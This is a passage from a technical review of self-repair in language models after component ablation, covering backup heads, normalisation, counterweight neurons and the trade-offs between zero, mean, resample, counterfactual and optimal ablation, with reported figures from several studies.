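These figures are compatible with the 70% found by McGrath and colleagues, who ablated whole layers of a model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts and measured the logit of one token. A logit difference leaves out any response that raises both names equally, so it can show less repair than a single logit would. The Pythia results do show that a repair rate measured in a small model can't be assumed to hold in a large one.

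Ahmad and colleagues tested how four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge statements true or false. Before intervening, they chose neurons and other directions from the weights alone, by whether they promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. They then altered the one or two neurons that accounted for most of the verdict. Of the 81 directions that this change could affect, 52 reliably opposed it and 16 reinforced it. The ratio depends on how they chose the directions, so it is not an estimate for the models as a whole, but the result shows that a small net response can come from larger opposing responses that partly cancel out.

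None of these experiments rules out that later layers react to any change of a certain size, whatever information it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in an image model by comparing ablations with random changes of the same size at the same place. Compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the change. The language-model studies would be stronger with the same control. They also test no model larger than 12 billion parameters, and even those published in 2026 mostly use models released in 2024 or earlier. It is therefore unknown how much the largest current models compensate.

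### Does self-repair matter for finding circuits?

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a threat to circuit discovery than it seems. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide which components belong in it, not how much each contributes. Importance is also heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering far more than the rest. Suppose one head contributes 2.0 logits and most others contribute 0.05. If later components restore 70% of the first head's contribution, ablating it still lowers the logit by 0.6, which is enough for it to stand out.

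There is good evidence that importance is often distributed like this. Voita and colleagues estimated how much each head contributed to a translation by tracing the output back through the network, without ablating anything. In each layer a few heads ranked far above the others. In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, giving one or two neurons the values they would have had on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict, despite all the opposing responses. (This is a stronger intervention than an ablation, since it supplies misleading information as well as removing the original.)

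But the argument assumes that some of the effect always survives. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that it may not on narrow tasks, which are where researchers usually look for circuits. Knocking out all three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by only 5%. In Pythia-410M, removing the strongest retrieval heads, which together contributed half a logit, slightly raised it. A search that kept only components whose removal hurts the model would discard those heads, even though they contributed more than the others.

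The argument also holds only if repair rates are similar across components. Suppose head A contributes 1.0 logits and later components restore 90% of it, while head B contributes 0.3 and they restore nothing. Ablation then shows an effect of 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, which reverses their order. Rushing and Nanda concede that this can happen to borderline components. But repair rates varied greatly between heads in their own survey, so it could happen to others too. McGrath and colleagues say that the more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which would shrink the effects that are supposed to stand out.

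A pattern of a few large effects among many small ones can also be partly a product of ablating heads one at a time. If two heads do the same job, ablating either one alone doesn't lower performance, so both seem not to matter. The encoder heads that Michel and colleagues removed one at a time looked unimportant in this way, but removing most of them together caused a drop in performance more than twice the sum of all the single-head drops. They also tried using the single-head results to decide which heads to prune first, but a score based on how sensitive the intact model's error was to a slight change in each head's strength gave better results.

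## Experiments on why compensation happens

How misleading an ablation is depends on what caused the compensation. If another head takes over the ablated head's job, the small effect understates the head's contribution. But if a later neuron was already cancelling most of what the head wrote, the small effect is a fair measure of how much of it reached the output. Researchers have found examples of both, as well as a source of repair that needs no other component.

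### Normalisation

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number, S, that is proportional to the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda had expected attention heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repairing, but only this division could have repaired the last-layer heads of Pythia-1B. For a head in that position, they derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

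where S′ is the divisor after the ablation, and the original S is used to calculate the logit and the direct effects. The ablated stream is the original stream plus the change in the head's output. Dividing by S′ instead of S multiplies what each of these adds to the logit by S/S′, and subtracting the original logit gives the formula.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit changes by −0.31. Without the change in S, it would have fallen by 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19. A 2% change in the divisor restores more than a third of the loss because it acts on the whole logit, not just the head's part of it.

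This counts as repair only if the ablation makes S smaller. Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation usually shrinks S because components tend to write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the sum, and a replacement taken from an unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way. The effect should be strongest where the head strongly predicts the right token, since other components probably predict it there too.

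To check this, they ablated one last-layer head of Pythia-160M across 1 million tokens and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. S/S′ exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages don't describe heads in general. Zero-ablating another last-layer head of the same model sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been adding to it.

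Rushing and Nanda also roughly estimated how much normalisation contributes to self-repair across models. For each head, they took the total self-repair on its top 2% of tokens, subtracted the changes in the contributions of later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. This remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers. They warn against taking the number literally, because they capped each token's share at 0% and 100%, and on many tokens the repair from normalisation was larger than the head's whole direct effect. The 30% average could therefore partly mean that normalisation more than made up for the loss on 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

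They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the model restores 0.6 of it, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, or half of the repair.

Repair of this kind doesn't show whether another component holds the ablated head's information. It multiplies every logit by the same factor, so by itself it can't change which token ranks first, though it widens the gaps between logits. The average logit difference on the IOI prompts was 3.56, and a factor of 1.02 would add only 0.07. This repair should therefore be smaller in studies that measure logit differences than in studies that track a single large logit. The figures that Gupta and colleagues report for GPT-2 XL fit this, since reduced copy suppression and the other components account for 0.83 of the 0.97 logits of repair, leaving 0.14 for normalisation.

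A researcher can remove this source of repair by holding S at its original value during the ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either doing this or avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the stream's length the most.

### Neurons that erase less

McGrath and colleagues found that much of the response to an ablated layer came from later MLP layers erasing less. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They count a neuron as erasing a head's output only if it responds to that head, for example by removing 0.7x when the head adds x. If some earlier component drives both the head and the neuron, the neuron keeps subtracting after the head is ablated, so it contributes no self-repair.

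In one experiment, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they selected the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose the most. In most cases, the neuron had been lowering that logit and now lowered it less, although the layer as a whole nearly always raised it. The selection method explains part of this result, because neurons that started low had the most room to rise.

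A second experiment, in four models, instead chose tokens by the head's direct effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron did so on average.

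These neurons are only part of the layer's response. Roughly 60% of the layer's neurons barely changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts in both directions and partly cancelled out. The neurons that repaired the most also differed from text to text. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher could not use one list of erasing neurons to correct for them in every text.

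Attention heads can erase too, as in the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues described.

### Attention that moves to another position

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of vectors, called values, that it reads from those positions. Because the weights add up to 1, lowering one raises the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this hides a score's importance whenever the head can read the same information from another position.

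In their example, the weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If a researcher ablates either of the first two scores, softmax moves its weight to the other one and the output is still 1. Ablating both sends the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

Gradients miss the effect as well. A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a very small change, and researchers use it as a cheap substitute for running thousands of ablations. Let z be the answer's logit, s_k the weight on position k, and g_k the sensitivity of z to that weight. The gradient for the score a_j at position j is

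∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k).

If the head's output feeds directly into z in the example, g is 1, 1 and 0 for the three positions. For the first position, the sum contains 0.5 × (1 − 1) and 0 × (1 − 0), so the gradient is 0, even though z is fully sensitive to the weight at that position. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient approaches zero whenever all positions with substantial weight contribute equally.

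Having the same information at several positions can't protect a head whose whole output a researcher replaces, since that removes what the head copies from every position at once. It matters when a researcher ablates earlier components that help determine where the head attends. If the ablation makes the head attend less to one mention of a name, the head may copy the name from another mention. This counts as redundancy in this literature because both positions already hold the information in the intact model.

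Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal sensitivities. Every input contained some, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets. These counts depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose only to get a manageable set. As a check, they ablated the two largest scores in these cases together, and the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

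They did not measure how much of the self-repair seen after ablating heads or layers comes from softmax redistributing attention between positions. Their method gives indirect evidence, because it corrects gradients for both this redistribution and normalisation. They scored it on how well it identified the words that a model's answer depended on. For Llama-3.2 1B on a set of yes/no questions, the score was 0.69 with both corrections, 0.68 without the softmax correction and 0.36 without the normalisation correction. The relative importance of the two corrections varied, and in Qwen-2.5 3B dropping the normalisation correction often improved the score. Still, attention moving between positions may be very common and yet account for little of the total self-repair.

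### Why training might produce compensation

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as one possible reason why a trained model would contain several heads that can do the same job. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a current guess at the answer, and each layer updates that guess to reduce the remaining error instead of doing one fixed step in a long procedure. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. Several later heads can read that signal, and the earliest of them copies the name and writes a second signal that cancels the first. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal stays in the stream and a later head copies the name, which looks like backup even though no head is dedicated to that role.

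The behaviour of the backup heads in GPT-2 small fits this explanation. Rushing and Nanda also tested whether heads respond to their own output. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads and ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, and its contribution shrank further when they added three or five times its output. This would be expected if its output includes a signal that the task is done. But other heads contributed more when they read their own output, and some showed a mix of both responses. Rushing and Nanda don't say how common each response is. An input containing five copies of a head's output is also unlike anything the model processed in training.

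There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Anecdotally, previous token heads and induction heads show no repair. These heads sit early or midway through the model, where many later layers could take over, so a general tendency to complete unfinished work should be most visible there. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may always need these heads, so making their work conditional would bring no benefit. Circuits with several dependent steps are also hard for the hypothesis to explain. The S-inhibition heads have to act before the name movers can select a name, and a model can't easily repeat that sequence at every layer. The hypothesis may be true of some tasks, such as copying a name, and false of many others.

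McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components sometimes fail during ordinary training, which they call "natural dropout". If so, training could favor spare capacity directly, because compensation would be useful in itself. Under iterative inference, compensation is a side effect of how computation is shared across layers. Testing natural dropout would first require showing that components do fail during training, and often enough to affect what the model learns.

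### The dose of an ablation

Ahmad and colleagues think the search for spare capacity starts from a mistaken description. An ablation shows a component's contribution at only two points, before and after, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's signal. To tell the two apart, they varied the size of the disturbance.

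Their true and false statements came in pairs that differ in a single fact, and they call the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict the core. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner statement. With midpoint m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and contrast Δ = a(x′) − a(x), setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has for the partner statement. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, where it carries no information about which statement the model was given.

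Setting a neuron to zero can be a quite different intervention on each of two paired statements. Suppose the activations are 3 and −1, so m = 1 and Δ = −4. Zero ablation gives λ = 2(1 − 0)/(−4) = −0.5. This is past the neutral point, so the ablation removes the signal and adds half of the opposite one. On the partner statement, Δ is +4 and λ is 0.5, so half of the signal remains.

Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average but can be far from neutral for a single pair. If the average activation is 1.2, the pair above gets a dose of 0.1. For a pair with activations of 1.1 and 0.9, the dose is 2, which doubles the signal the ablation was meant to remove. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplied the replacement.

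Ahmad and colleagues argue that in every earlier measurement of self-repair, the data determined the dose. This could explain some of the token-to-token noise that Rushing and Nanda found. But Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's survey, and the dose is defined only relative to a partner text with the opposite answer, which ordinary web text lacks.

### Counterweights and relays

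To find out how the rest of the model responds, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of one later direction at a time. A direction here is a neuron or a comparable single channel of an attention head or MLP layer. The measurement has three steps:

1. Set the core to dose λ on one statement, and to the mirror-image value on its partner.
2. Record the later direction's activation in the altered run on the partner statement.
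3. Put that activation into the altered run on the original statement. The fall in the score of the correct verdict relative to the wrong one is the direction's contribution, E.

The core is equally disturbed before and after step 3, so the damage from the disturbance alone cancels out. A positive E means the direction supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means the direction opposes it.

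Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions lay close to straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The intercept, own, is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope, γ, says how that contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on. One with a negative slope is a counterweight. Their fitted lines give these contributions, in logits:

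| Direction | γ | Intact model (λ = 1) | No core signal (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight neuron, Qwen2.5-7B | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Counterweight neuron, Mistral-7B | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
| Counterweight neuron, Gemma-2-9B | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Counterweight attention direction, Mistral-7B | −0.08 | +0.22 | +0.30 | +0.39 |
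| Relay neuron, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

The Qwen counterweight neuron opposes the correct verdict throughout, even when the core loses its signal and the neuron's contribution rises by 1.16 logits. An ablation study would record that rise as self-repair. The Gemma neuron also opposes the correct verdict at first, but supports it once the signal is reversed. At that dose, it restored 17% of what the intervention had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones.

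The attention direction in Mistral, by contrast, supports the correct verdict in the intact model and supports it more as the core weakens, much as a backup would. Ahmad and colleagues classify it as a counterweight because its slope is negative, so a direction with that label doesn't always oppose the verdict.

Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, six narrowly missed the threshold for a reliable difference, and seven had slopes near zero. The test did not show whether the responses were linear.

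Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the responses were linear by fitting each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then running the models at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. This counts against sudden activation, because a component that switches on below some threshold would have stayed flat and then risen. The responses did curve slightly, however. On the same points, curves through the three fitted doses had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, measured relative to the uncertainty of each point. Past full reversal, most responses levelled off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines.

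The trained weights partly predict the slopes. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the vector the core writes matches the vectors the direction reads, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match does not predict the slope's sign. It also correlates about as well with the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model as with the size of the slope, so it may partly reflect which directions matter to the verdict.

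The same directions responded in the base versions of all four models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the response does not come from that training. In the base version of Qwen, they restored 22% to 27% of the verdict that the intervention had removed, compared with 9% to 10% in the instruction-tuned version.

### Testing the IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues' method of choosing directions for the true/false task could have favoured ones that react to the core. The IOI circuit is a better test in this respect because other researchers had already decided which heads belong to it. In this test, the core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and each prompt was paired with a version in which the two names were swapped.

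The change could reach ten heads in later layers, and seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. These seven are the negative head 10.7, the name mover 10.0, four of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues named, and head 11.6, which is not one of those eight. None of the 12 heads that the change could not reach had a reliable slope.

Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, and the other six together came to −0.36. The response of head 11.10, the second negative head, was not linear at first. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost four times as steep, because head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached 11.10. A compensating head can therefore itself be compensated for, so a head that barely reacts in one ablation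 experiment may react strongly when another head is prevented from reacting.

The evidence still comes from only two tasks, in which every prompt has a single answer word and a natural opposite. Ahmad and colleagues say it is an open question how the results carry over to other tasks, especially writing longer text.

### Why 30% and 4.5% do not conflict

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This figure is not directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because the two percentages have different denominators. Rushing and Nanda measured the repair from rescaling all the logits as a fraction of the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the change in one later neuron's contribution could come from rescaling that neuron's output.

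Rescaling by a factor of 1.02 can have a large effect on one measure and a negligible effect on the other. It adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, which is 40% of a lost direct effect of 0.5. It changes a neuron's contribution of −0.5 by only −0.01. If that contribution rises to +0.5 after the intervention, the effect of rescaling is about 1% of the size of the change and in the opposite direction. Rescaling can't explain such a rise, because multiplying by a positive factor never changes the sign.

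The interventions also differ, because ablation usually shortens the residual stream, whereas reversing a signal replaces it with one of similar size and need not shorten the stream. In Qwen and Gemma, the stream even grew on true statements as the dose went further past neutral. The 4.5% also comes from an extreme dose of −7, and at full reversal the largest share was 0.6%. Ahmad and colleagues checked one neuron in each of three models, and they say the result does not transfer to ablations that delete a component, for which they still recommend holding the divisor fixed. That concession weakens their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation, since it leaves at least normalisation as a separate cause in the experiments where researchers first observed self-repair.

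### A response to damage, or the release of opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair comes from a drop in opposition that already existed in the intact model. Their best evidence is the neurons that push against the correct verdict in the intact model and push less once the core's signal weakens. Copy suppression and the erasing neurons fit the same description. In such cases no other component takes over the ablated component's work, and its small total effect is not very misleading.

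But the name mover 10.0 also has a negative slope, and it helps to produce the right name in the intact model. So do some of the backup heads. When the other name movers weaken, these heads add more of the right answer. A straight line shows only that a head responds in proportion to the core's signal, not whether the head is opposing less or helping more. To tell which, a researcher has to look at what the head contributes before the ablation, as in the table above.

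Even the backup heads fit the idea of release, in a sense. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers inhibit the backup heads in every ordinary run, so weakening the name movers lifts that inhibition. Nothing in the model needs to detect that a component has failed. Here, however, the ablation releases a second source of the answer rather than removing opposition to it.

Even in the IOI circuit, it is uncertain how much compensation comes from components that erase less and how much from components that supply more. McDougall and colleagues measured the net change in later components' direct contributions, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of it. In the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues report, one of those heads, 10.7, responded more than twice as much as the other six heads combined. The measures differ because a slope includes effects that pass through later heads,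 and because reversing the name movers' signal also gives 10.7 the wrong name to suppress. Gupta and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 XL don't separate the two kinds of compensation either, because one total covers both neurons that erase less and heads that supply more.

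## Comparisons of zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Every measurement of compensation also depends on what replaces the ablated component, because the replacement can do damage of its own. Wang and colleagues used an average, McGrath and colleagues used values from other prompts, and Gupta and colleagues used zeros.

### What each replacement asks

Let A(x) be the component's output on a text x, let X′ be another text drawn at random, and let π(x) be an altered version of x. E denotes an average over texts.

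| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the output change if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | Does it matter how this text's value differs from the average? |
| Resample | A(X′) | Would the value from another text do as well? |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Does the model use what differs between x and its altered version? |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X′))] | Would the average over altered texts do as well? |
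| Optimal | a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss | How well can the model do with no information from the component? |

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the current input x. Counterfactual ablation is partial because it takes the replacement from an altered input, π(x), that keeps most of x.

Suppose a head outputs h = 3 + s, where s is +1 on half of the texts and −1 on the other half. A later neuron computes max(0, h − 1).

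| Text | Neuron's output, intact | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = +1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 or 1 |
| s = −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 or 1 |

When s = +1, zero ablation lowers the neuron's output by 3 and mean ablation lowers it by 1. Resampling lowers it by 0 or 2, which averages 1. Zero ablation has a larger effect because it also removes the constant 3, which the head writes on every text and which therefore carries no information about this one. If a head always wrote exactly 3, the neuron would output 2 on every text, and zero ablation would lower that by 2. Zero ablation of the original head also lowers the output by 2 on average, so its average effect is the same whether or not the head carries information.

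The example also shows a trap in averaging. Mean ablation lowers the output by 1 when s = +1 and raises it by 1 when s = −1, so the average change is 0 even though the neuron has lost all its information about s. Squaring the changes before averaging avoids this. If the output responds linearly to the component with strength c, and the component's output has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared change is

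- c²(μ² + σ²) for zero ablation,
- c²σ² for mean ablation,
- 2c²σ² for resample ablation.

Resample ablation has twice the effect of mean ablation because it removes this text's deviation from the average and adds another text's deviation. The doubling is not evidence of the component's importance. Zero and mean ablation give similar results when the square of the component's mean output (μ²) is small compared with its variance (σ²), which a researcher can check before ablating.

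Whether the constant 3 counts as information depends on the set of texts. If every text in the set is an IOI prompt, and the head writes 0 on all other kinds of text, later components can use the 3 to identify an IOI prompt. Mean ablation over IOI prompts preserves that signal, whereas zero ablation, or mean ablation over general text, removes it. There is therefore a case for zero ablation when studying how the model recognises the task, provided that the component's usual output on other text is close to zero.

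### Values that never occur in training

The mean can be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a head's output h is +1 or −1 equally often, and later neurons together compute its absolute value, |h|. The intact output is always 1. The mean of h is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0, even though the output never depended on the sign of h. Resampling correctly leaves the output at 1. The main argument for resampling is that the replacement is always a value that the component produces on some real text. Li and Janson list Chan and colleagues (2022), McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda among those who use it.

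But a real value can mislead the model. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier with two inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%. If a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier instead becomes certain of the wrong label, so the measured damage is much greater than the damage from losing the information.

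Resampling can also combine values that never occur together in the intact model, even though each is normal on its own. Suppose two heads always write the same s, and a later neuron outputs the size of the difference between them. In the intact model, the difference is always 0, so the neuron is never active. Resampling one head makes the difference 2 half of the time, which activates the neuron.

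Researchers often object that ablation takes the model off-distribution, into states that did not occur in training. Li and Janson think this objection is too crude for internal components. The other neurons in a layer usually come close to determining a neuron's value, so nearly any change to that value produces a combination that never occurred. Many such changes are harmless because later components respond as they would have without the change. The classifier example also shows that a replacement can do harm even when the resulting state did occur in training.

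Li and Janson argue that zero ablation measures the loss of information more accurately in models trained with dropout, because dropout sets activations to zero during training. But they also expect dropout to produce more redundancy, which would make these models harder to analyze.

How much damage an ablation does depends partly on details of the procedure. IOI prompts differ in length, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the average over the dataset includes only that prompt and keeps the information the ablation should remove. Li and Janson therefore pool the late positions. They also do not ablate the padding token at the start of each text. Its value is the same for every text, and attention heads may attend to it when nothing else gives a strong signal, so replacing it would disturb the model without removing any information.

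### Counterfactual ablation

Counterfactual ablation limits clashes by keeping the altered text as close as possible to the original. In the IOI prompts, for example, only the names differ. Another common test, the greater-than task, uses prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with digits above 12. The altered prompt uses a first year ending in 01, so any later year is a valid answer.

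Counterfactual ablation tests only for information that differs between the two prompts. A head that detects that the sentence calls for a name would have the same output on both IOI prompts, so ablating it this way would show no effect even if the model couldn't do the task without that head. The method still suits a researcher who wants to know how the model chooses between names, but the lack of an effect doesn't support the claim that the head is unused.

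Good pairs are also hard to find outside artificial tasks. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so replacing values position by position gives one word the value for another. Swapping two sentences, or misspelling a word so that it splits into more tokens, causes the same problem. Li and Janson note that Heimersheim and Nanda, and also Zhang and Nanda (2024), recommend the counterfactual method, but doubt that it can be extended to broad behaviour on ordinary text.

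### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson instead ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component's information. They measure the loss by KL divergence, which compares the ablated model's probabilities for the next word with the intact model's. It is 0 if the two agree exactly, and 0.69 if the intact model gives an answer a probability of 100% and the ablated model gives it 50%.

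Let M(x) be the intact model's output and M(x, a) its output when the component writes a. The expected loss from always writing a is

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

and the optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g smallest. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, so they find only an approximation to a*.

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the component with a*. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so their losses are g(0) and g at the mean. Resample ablation draws a new value each time, independently of the text, so its expected loss is an average of g over those values, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). If the output responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, a* is the mean, so optimal ablation can be seen as an extension of mean ablation to models where these conditions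 don't hold.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above the optimal ablation loss comes from the replacement value and not from the missing information, since a* carries no more information about the text than other replacements and gives a lower loss. They acknowledge that the optimal loss may still include some damage from the replacement. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that has a neutral effect on later components.

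Optimal ablation complicates the study of self-repair because a search for the lowest loss will favour a constant that activates other mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the name movers' ordinary output inhibits the backup heads, so a constant that inhibits them less would help the ablated model predict "Mary". Optimal ablation could then make the name movers look even less important than mean ablation does. Li and Janson concede that their method may elicit mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. But their main test is IOI, the task on which Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, so this argument is not very reassuring. Optimal ablation is a good measure of dependence, meaning whether the model needs a component's information to do the task, but it doesn't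 show whether the model uses that information in an ordinary run.

### Comparisons on single components

To compare the methods, Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers on IOI prompts.

| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
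| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

Replacing the median component's output with the best constant caused about a third as much loss as mean ablation and just over a tenth as much as zero ablation. If Li and Janson are right about the source of the excess loss, most of what mean and zero ablation measured on a typical component was damage from the replacement.

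The ablation method also affected how components ranked. The correlation between the zero ablation and counterfactual ablation rankings was only 0.590, so a researcher who kept the top twenty components under one method could get a substantially different list under the other. The mean and resample ablation rankings were about equally close to the counterfactual ranking. The optimal ablation ranking was closest, which Li and Janson count in its favour, though this is an advantage only if the counterfactual ranking is a good standard.

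The last two rows also hide a difference between optimal and counterfactual ablation. The two methods gave nearly the same loss on the median component, but the average loss was more than eight times as high under counterfactual ablation. They must therefore differ greatly on a minority of components that have large effects under counterfactual ablation, which are the components a circuit search would pick out.

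*Successor Heads* includes a comparison on ordinary text, using a head in Pythia-1.4B that turns an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". The researchers ablated the head on 128 passages from the Pile, found where this made the model's predictions worse, and sorted the added loss by what the head was doing there.

| Share of the added loss from predicting the next item | Mean | Resample |
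|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect effect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total effect | 27% | 30% |

The choice between mean and resample ablation moved the share by about five points at most, much less than the choice between direct and indirect effects did. The other tasks that *Successor Heads* identifies, such as completing acronyms, also kept similar shares of the total effect, so both methods support the same account of what the head does. But if resampling had doubled the damage everywhere, every share would have stayed the same, so the result does not show that the two methods give similar estimates of how much the head matters.

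### Noise in the input

Another way to remove information is to add random noise. Meng and colleagues (2022) used it to find where a model retrieves facts. They added noise to the tokens naming the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored one part of the model at a time to its original value and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. Restoring a part reverses an ordinary ablation, since it puts information in. Noise removes only part of the tokens' information, and it can produce vectors unlike those of any real word.

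Li and Janson repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with a constant in place of the noisy tokens. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%. Most parts of the model seemed to help slightly with noise, whereas with the constant a few helped a lot and most hardly at all. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, but no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

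The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson chose a separate constant for each part of the model to make restoring that part work as well as possible. This choice can't explain why the middle layers recovered less. A researcher using noise might have reported that these layers play a small part in recalling the fact, while one using the constants might have left them out.

### Removing a circuit

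Zero and mean ablation can give very similar results when researchers remove a whole circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the two in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They scored components with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Each task's circuit contained the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They removed the circuit by setting its outputs either to zero or to their averages over altered versions of the prompts.

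Across 180 combinations of model, task and removed circuit, the drops in accuracy under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for both scoring methods. Li and Subramani also compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and type. The figures below show how much more accuracy was lost by removing the circuit than by removing the random set, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

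| Circuit | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Single neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The largest differences were in the neuron circuits that RelP found in two Llama models, where the figure fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36 when the mean replaced zero. The conclusion that the models depend on these circuits holds under both ablations. So does the study's main negative result, that removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit did. For EAP-IG, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation.

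This agreement is weaker evidence about single heads. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers and included most of each model's 26. A model that loses most of its MLP layers will probably fail no matter which constants replace them. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when a different word becomes the top prediction, whereas Li and Janson's loss changes with any shift in the probabilities. Li and Subramani did not try resample or optimal ablation.

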